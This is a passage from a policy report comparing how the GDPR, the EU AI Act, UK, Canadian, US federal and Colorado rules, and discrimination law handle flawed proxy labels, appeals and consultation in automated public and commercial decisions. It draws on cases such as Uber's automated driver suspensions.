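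Documents from three places cannot show that this happened, though it easily could have. To find out, researchers would have to follow agencies from before such a law until some years after it, recording changes to labels, thresholds and decisions to deploy as well as meetings. Gaikwad and colleagues describe a related risk, "legitimacy before protection", in which a government's published lists of its AI systems and plans for governing them win public trust before anyone has a binding way to challenge a decision. They treat this as a hypothesis to test by checking whether North Carolina's promised protections arrive on schedule.

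To help with the mismatch, Gaikwad and colleagues suggest comparing the groups a document says it serves with the people who sat on the relevant body or gave evidence. That comparison would have exposed the absence of families in Allegheny, but Amsterdam would have passed because benefit recipients sat on its Participation Council. Counting the changes participants achieved would also have made Amsterdam look better than it was, since it removed several variables from its model when the Council wanted the whole model scrapped. And if operators were judged by such a count, they could add variables to a first draft just to remove them later.

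## What the law requires of proxies, appeals and participation

Amsterdam could overrule its Participation Council because the Council's advice had no legal force. The laws that bind operators mostly concern whether a person made the decision, what the operator has to disclose, and how someone can object. This table compares six sets of rules.

| Rule | Must the operator justify the proxy? | Can a person contest the decision? | Must the operator hear affected people before use? | Who can force a change? |
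|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: General Data Protection Regulation (in force) | No, but it must explain how it decides | Yes, if no person was meaningfully involved | Only "where appropriate" | Data protection authorities and courts |
| EU: AI Act (mostly from December 2027) | Partly | It gives a right to an explanation, not to a new decision | No | National regulators |
| UK: Article 22C (in force) | No | Yes, if no person was meaningfully involved | No | The data protection regulator and courts |
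| Canada: directive for federal departments (in force) | Partly | Through existing appeals | No | The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |
| US: memorandum M-25-21 for federal agencies (in force) | Partly | Agencies must offer human review or appeal where appropriate | Only where appropriate | Agency leaders and the White House budget office |
| Colorado: SB 26-189 (from January 2027) | No, but it must describe the system's role | Yes, by requesting human review after an adverse decision | No | The state's attorney general |

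None of the six clearly requires an operator to prove that its label measures the goal. Australia is not in the table because its proposal is not yet law. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the Attorney-General will lead the work. After Robodebt, the Royal Commission asked for a clear path to review and for experts to have access to algorithms. A law that did both would provide for appeals and help with checking proxies, but it would not give affected people a say before a system is used.

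### Article 22 and decisions without a person

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone a benefit has a legal effect, and the regulation lists the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a similarly significant effect. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces this restriction to a 1978 French law that barred courts from assessing a person's behavior solely by automated means.

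An operator may still make such a decision if a contract requires it, a law authorizes it or the person explicitly consents. When the decision rests on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, but European data protection authorities have stated in guidelines that a token review does not count as human involvement. Article 22 may therefore still apply if an inspector in the benefits office always follows the score, but a claimant would need evidence of how the inspector works to show that it does.

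Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice have made the article more useful. In December 2023, in a case about the credit bureau SCHUFA, the court decided that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The article can therefore apply to the company that chose the label, as well as to the lender that used the score. In February 2025 the court ruled that operators must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. An operator that wants to protect a trade secret must submit its claim to a regulator or court instead of refusing to answer. Rijo reports that an Austrian court then gave a credit agency four weeks to provide a proper explanation.

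An applicant could learn this way that a lender predicts missed payments from the length of credit history. That might be enough to suspect a mismatch, but Article 22 gives the applicant no right to have the lender predict something else.

### The Uber fine

From 2018 to 2022, Uber's software monitored drivers' behavior and their ratings from passengers. If it flagged possible fraud, or if a driver's ratings fell too low, it automatically blocked the driver's account temporarily, which stopped the driver from earning money through Uber. If the ratings stayed low, it blocked the account permanently.

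A group of 171 French drivers complained to the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights association, which took their complaints to the French data protection regulator in 2020. The case passed to the Dutch regulator because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands. In August 2026 the Dutch regulator fined Uber €824,990,000, the second-largest fine under the GDPR according to Sterling in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

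The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that Uber was fined for making fully automated decisions about drivers and for telling them too little about this. Uber has stopped both violations. It has also appealed, so there is no final judgment yet.

Passenger ratings are a questionable proxy for good driving, since a passenger may mark a driver down for heavy traffic or a high fare. The Dutch regulator did not have to consider this. CNIL, the French regulator, describes the problem in the case as the "complete absence of human intervention" in *Automated decisions* (2026). The GDPR prohibits neither scoring drivers nor deactivating them, as Rijo (2026) points out in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*. Monique Verdier, deputy chair of the Dutch regulator, said the decisions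 "should have been looked at first by a human being".

A company could therefore comply by adding a competent reviewer and keep the same ratings and the same threshold. Suppose a platform blocks drivers whose average rating is below 4.5 out of 5. Two drivers are equally good, and fair-minded passengers give both an average of 4.8. But one passenger in ten dislikes the second driver's accent and gives a rating of 1. The second driver's average is then

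0.9 × 4.8 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.42.

A reviewer who checks a driver's rating will find that it was calculated correctly. To see how it is flawed as a proxy, the reviewer would have to compare many drivers using other evidence, such as accident records. Review would probably help more with suspicions of fraud, because a driver can often explain a strange route or a canceled trip.

The case also shows how a collective complaint can overcome some limits of individual appeals, since no driver had to prove a pattern alone. The same complaint had already led to fines of €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers and €290 million in 2024 for sending their data outside the EU. The latest fine is about 1.85 percent of Uber's worldwide turnover, a little under half the legal maximum. But it came six years after the complaint and four years after the period it covers. The money goes to the state, so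 drivers who lost income have to seek compensation separately.

### The British gap

The UK used to have the same Article 22 as the EU. On February 5, 2026, it replaced that article with four new ones, which generally permit significant automated decisions as long as the operator provides safeguards. The safeguards, listed in Article 22C, let a person receive information about the decision, respond to it, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter rules still apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

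Huq (2026) points out in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that these rights do not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement, even if AI materially influenced the outcome. For example, the Department for Work and Pensions uses AI to help select Universal Credit claims for review, but says that staff make every decision. If their involvement is meaningful, claimants can still appeal in the ordinary way but have no rights under Article 22C. The law treats a human reviewer as a substitute for the safeguards, although reviewers often miss the errors that people would need those safeguards to challenge.

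Huq proposes to fill the gap for public authorities with an older duty to ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. Lord Diplock, one of the judges, described this duty in a 1970s case about schools in Tameside. A newly elected council there had decided to keep its selective grammar schools. The education secretary doubted that it could choose pupils in time, because teachers had threatened not to cooperate, and ordered it to abolish selection as the previous council had planned. But he had not established whether the council could choose pupils without the teachers.

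Huq argues that when an official relies heavily on an AI recommendation, those steps should include asking whether the system is suitable and reliable. Diplock's first question also fits cases where a score predicts something other than what the official must decide. In the benefits office, the legal question is whether the claimant was overpaid, but the score predicts whether caseworkers would record fraud. An official who treats the score as an answer to the legal question has arguably asked the wrong question.

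Courts might not go this far. They generally let an authority decide how much to investigate, and they intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this standard is strict enough for AI. Huq thinks it is, because the more an official relies on a system, the more central information about that system becomes to a rational decision. Even if courts accept this argument, it would not apply to a private lender or employer.

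### What the EU postponed

The EU's AI Act does not depend on whether a person makes the final decision. It covers "high-risk" systems in areas such as employment, education, credit, public benefits and law enforcement. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the Act as it now stands. Five of its articles matter most here:

- Article 10 makes developers examine their assumptions about what their data are "supposed to measure and represent".
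- Article 14 requires them to build systems that people can oversee and override, and that help those people stay aware of automation bias.
- Article 26 tells operators to give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.
- Article 27 requires public bodies and some companies, including many lenders, to assess risks to fundamental rights before first use.
- Article 86 lets affected people ask the operator for a clear explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the main elements of that decision.

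Article 10 comes closest to requiring a justification of the proxy. A developer that took it seriously would have to write down why cost should represent medical need. But affected people have no right to read that reasoning, and Article 10 does not set a standard for how closely cost must match need. The Article 27 assessment focuses on harm and complaint procedures, so an operator could complete it without questioning the proxy.

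Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in July, postponed them from August 2026 to December 2027 for most systems that decide about people.

| What | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Articles 10, 14, 26 and 27 for new systems | December 2, 2027 |
| The Act's duties for older systems that public authorities use | By August 2, 2030 |
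| The Act's duties for other older systems | Only after a significant change in design |
| Article 86 | August 2, 2026, but see below |

"Older" means in use or on the market before December 2, 2027. A benefits office that starts using a score in November 2027 may therefore have until August 2030 to comply. A company that starts using a hiring tool that month could stay outside these rules as long as the tool's design stays much the same.

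It is unclear when people can start using the right in Article 86. The new regulation did not postpone the part of the Act that contains it, so its original date still stands. However, Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the article that defines them does not yet apply, so an operator could argue that nobody can use the right until December 2027. A delay would matter because, as *EU AI Act Article 86* notes, the right extends to decisions that involve a human, which Article 22 of the GDPR does not cover.

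The new regulation does help people who want to test a proxy. It lets more operators use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to look for bias, if this is strictly necessary and they follow strict safeguards. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions could test its model properly only for age, which shows why such data can matter. The regulation also gives bodies that protect fundamental rights stronger access to the documents that regulators hold under the Act.

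The Act may not cover some harmful systems, because its definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. That exclusion probably applies to a fixed formula like Robodebt's. Canada's directive expressly covers such software.

### Hearing people before use

European law imposes some weak duties to consult. Article 35 of the GDPR requires an operator to assess a risky use of personal data before it starts and, "where appropriate", to seek the views of affected people or their representatives. The operator decides whether seeking views is appropriate and does not have to follow them. This counts as consultation on Arnstein's ladder, one rung below placation, the level that Amsterdam's Participation Council reached.

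Platform workers have a stronger position, at least in law. The EU's Platform Work Directive (2024) gave member states until December 2, 2026, to pass laws requiring a person to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. Platforms must also evaluate the effects of their automated decisions at least every two years, with workers' representatives taking part. A platform with more than 250 workers in a country must pay for an expert to help those representatives.

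Uber's drivers could use such an evaluation to ask whether ratings measure good driving, and the expert would give them some of the technical help that patients lacked with the health-cost score. The drivers would still have no vote on what replaced the ratings. The duty also depends on how each country writes and enforces its law.

### Canada's directive and register

Canada's federal government has had rules for automated decisions since 2019. They cover any technology that "assists or replaces" human judgment in a federal administrative decision, so they have no gap like the British one. Before using a system, a department completes the questionnaire described in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which has 65 questions about risk and 41 about ways to reduce it. The answers place the system at one of four impact levels.

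The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, as it stood in April 2024, sets stricter requirements for systems at higher impact levels. At least one outside expert must review any system above the lowest level, and the department must publish the findings or a summary of them. At the top two levels, a person must make the final decision. The Treasury Board must approve any system at the highest level.

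Two of these duties could expose a bad proxy. An outside expert can question the label before it harms anyone, and departments must publish how effectively each system meets its program's objectives. The published results could reveal a mismatch between overpayments and fraud records if the benefits office measured the two separately, but they would hide it if the office counted more recorded fraud as success.

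Under Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, affected people have no role in the expert review. The department must tell them how to challenge a decision, but the directive creates no new appeal. The Treasury Board decides what happens to a department that breaks the rules. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* lists the directive's broad duties: impact assessment, transparency, quality, recourse and public reporting.

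In November 2025 Canada also published a register of federal AI systems. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analyzed all 409 entries, which came from 42 departments and agencies. About 86 percent of the systems were for use by government employees. The entries give details such as a system's purpose, developer and data sources, but rarely explain how staff are trained, how uncertain the results are or how much freedom staff have to disagree with them. Das and colleagues conclude that a register like this risks offering "visibility without contestability".

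One entry describes software that the border agency uses to flag high-risk travelers and goods. The software draws on 28 banks of personal data, the most of any registered system, but the register includes almost nothing about how officers interpret its flags. A traveler who read the entry could not tell whether a flag forces an officer to act. Das and colleagues also could not find Chinook, a well-known tool for processing visa applications, in the register under that name.

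They cite another study that found published government assessments for only 4 percent of 303 automated tools. The directive applies only to administrative decisions, and many government tools translate, search or summarize, so departments did not necessarily break the rules in the other 96 percent. But someone trying to find out why a department chose a label will usually find no published assessment.

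Das and colleagues studied the register rather than the systems, so their results do not show how well officers use the software. People can appeal without using a register, but it can give them the first clue that a score exists. A register would be more useful if each entry named the label and the office that handles complaints.

### Who can invoke a rule

Many of these differences are about who can act when an operator breaks a rule. Gaikwad and colleagues describe a range from a duty on an agency, to a right that a public official enforces, to a right that a person can enforce in court. Canada's directive and the American memorandum are near the start of this range, and the GDPR is near the end, since a person can complain to a regulator or sue.

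The White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025 to govern how federal agencies use AI. It requires testing, an impact assessment, monitoring and human oversight for uses with a high impact on people. The assessment could reveal that the data do not suit the purpose, but the agency carries it out itself. Executive rules like these can also change easily. According to Gaikwad and colleagues, M-25-21 kept the requirements for appeals and human oversight from its 2024 predecessor but dropped the requirements that agencies notify people and let them opt out.

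Recent events weaken the claim by Gaikwad and colleagues that legislation is durable. They see it as slower than executive rules but harder to revoke. The EU postponed much of its AI Act before it applied, and Colorado repealed its first AI law before it took effect.

Holland & Knight (2026) calls Colorado's 2024 law the first in the United States to impose broad obligations on both developers and users of high-risk AI. Its replacement, SB 26-189, became law on May 14, 2026, a few weeks before the 2024 law was due to take effect. Morrison Foerster (2026) describes the new law as "lighter-touch". According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), it will apply from January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it.

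The new law covers tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions, including decisions that a person makes. According to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, the operator has 30 days after an adverse decision to describe the technology's role in plain language. The person affected by the decision can see the personal data the technology used, correct factual errors and ask for meaningful human review.

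The right to correct errors would not help much against a bad proxy. In Robodebt, the yearly income figures were often accurate, and the mistake was to average them. The patients' costs in the health software were accurate too. Human review could help more if the reviewer is allowed to reject the averaging or look beyond cost, but it would help only one person at a time.

According to Lathrop GPM, the law also excludes tools used solely to summarize, organize or present information for human review. But a summary that omits a claimant's payslip can still determine what the reviewer decides.

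Only the attorney general can enforce the law. People cannot sue under it, as Gaikwad and colleagues note, and until 2030 the attorney general must notify a company before taking action, according to LegiList. This gives companies a chance to fix honest mistakes. But an office with limited staff will probably choose cases that affect many people, so it may never pursue one about a faulty label in a small agency.

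### Discrimination law and the label

Older anti-discrimination laws can sometimes apply to the choice of proxy. *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (Sargeant and Magnusson, 2025) explains how British law applies to prediction software, including whether an operator has chosen a legitimate outcome to predict.

British law prohibits indirect discrimination, which occurs when a neutral practice puts people with a protected characteristic, such as race or disability, at a particular disadvantage and the operator cannot justify it. If a British hospital used the health-cost score, a Black patient could argue that choosing cost as the label was such a practice because it disadvantaged Black patients. The patient would not have to prove why the disadvantage arose or that anyone intended it. The hospital would then have to show that using cost was a proportionate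 way to achieve a legitimate aim.

This comes closer than any rule in the table to making an operator defend its proxy. A rule introduced in 2024 also lets people outside the disadvantaged group bring a claim if they suffer the same disadvantage. A White patient with poor access to care might qualify.

But a claimant first has to show that the group is worse off, which usually takes other people's records. The law also protects only certain characteristics. Sargeant and Magnusson give the example of a lender that rejects people because they use an Android phone. This may penalize applicants for having less money, but poverty is not a protected characteristic in Britain. Irregular work is not protected either, so people wrongly flagged for having several employers would need to show a link to a protected characteristic. A proxy that is equally bad for every protected group raises no discrimination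 issue.

### The case against heavier duties

Operators have good reasons to worry about stricter rules. According to the EU's new regulation, the delay is partly due to unfinished technical standards and a lack of national bodies to check compliance, which made the burden heavier than expected. A company that has to prove its system is acceptable before the standards are finished may pay for work that it later has to repeat.

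Fixed duties also cost small operators more per decision. If an assessment takes 400 hours at $60 an hour, it costs $24,000. That is $2.40 per claim for the benefits office, which has 10,000 claims, but $48 per claim for an office with 500. The EU regulation weakened a duty to train staff for a similar reason. Operators must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they no longer have to ensure that staff understand it well enough. According to the regulation, the strict duty weighed particularly on smaller companies.

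Some duties could lead to worse decisions. If a law covers machine learning but not fixed formulas, an agency may choose a cruder formula to avoid the paperwork. If the agency stops using software, its caseworkers may be just as unfair, as Amsterdam's were. Operators may also write assessments that satisfy a regulator without examining the proxy. Das and colleagues, who want stronger accountability, warn of a similar "performative compliance exercise".

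These arguments are strongest against uniform duties and weaker against duties that increase with the stakes, as Canada's do. They are also weaker when applied to a large agency that can spread the cost over many decisions and whose mistakes can push people into debt. Postponing a right reduces protection for people who receive decisions in the meantime, even though the EU regulation is meant to cut burdens "without reducing the level of protection".

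A duty to prove that a proxy is valid would be hard to satisfy when nobody can observe the goal directly. Lawmakers could instead require an operator to state its goal and its label, test the label against two or three other outcomes, compare the results between groups and publish them.
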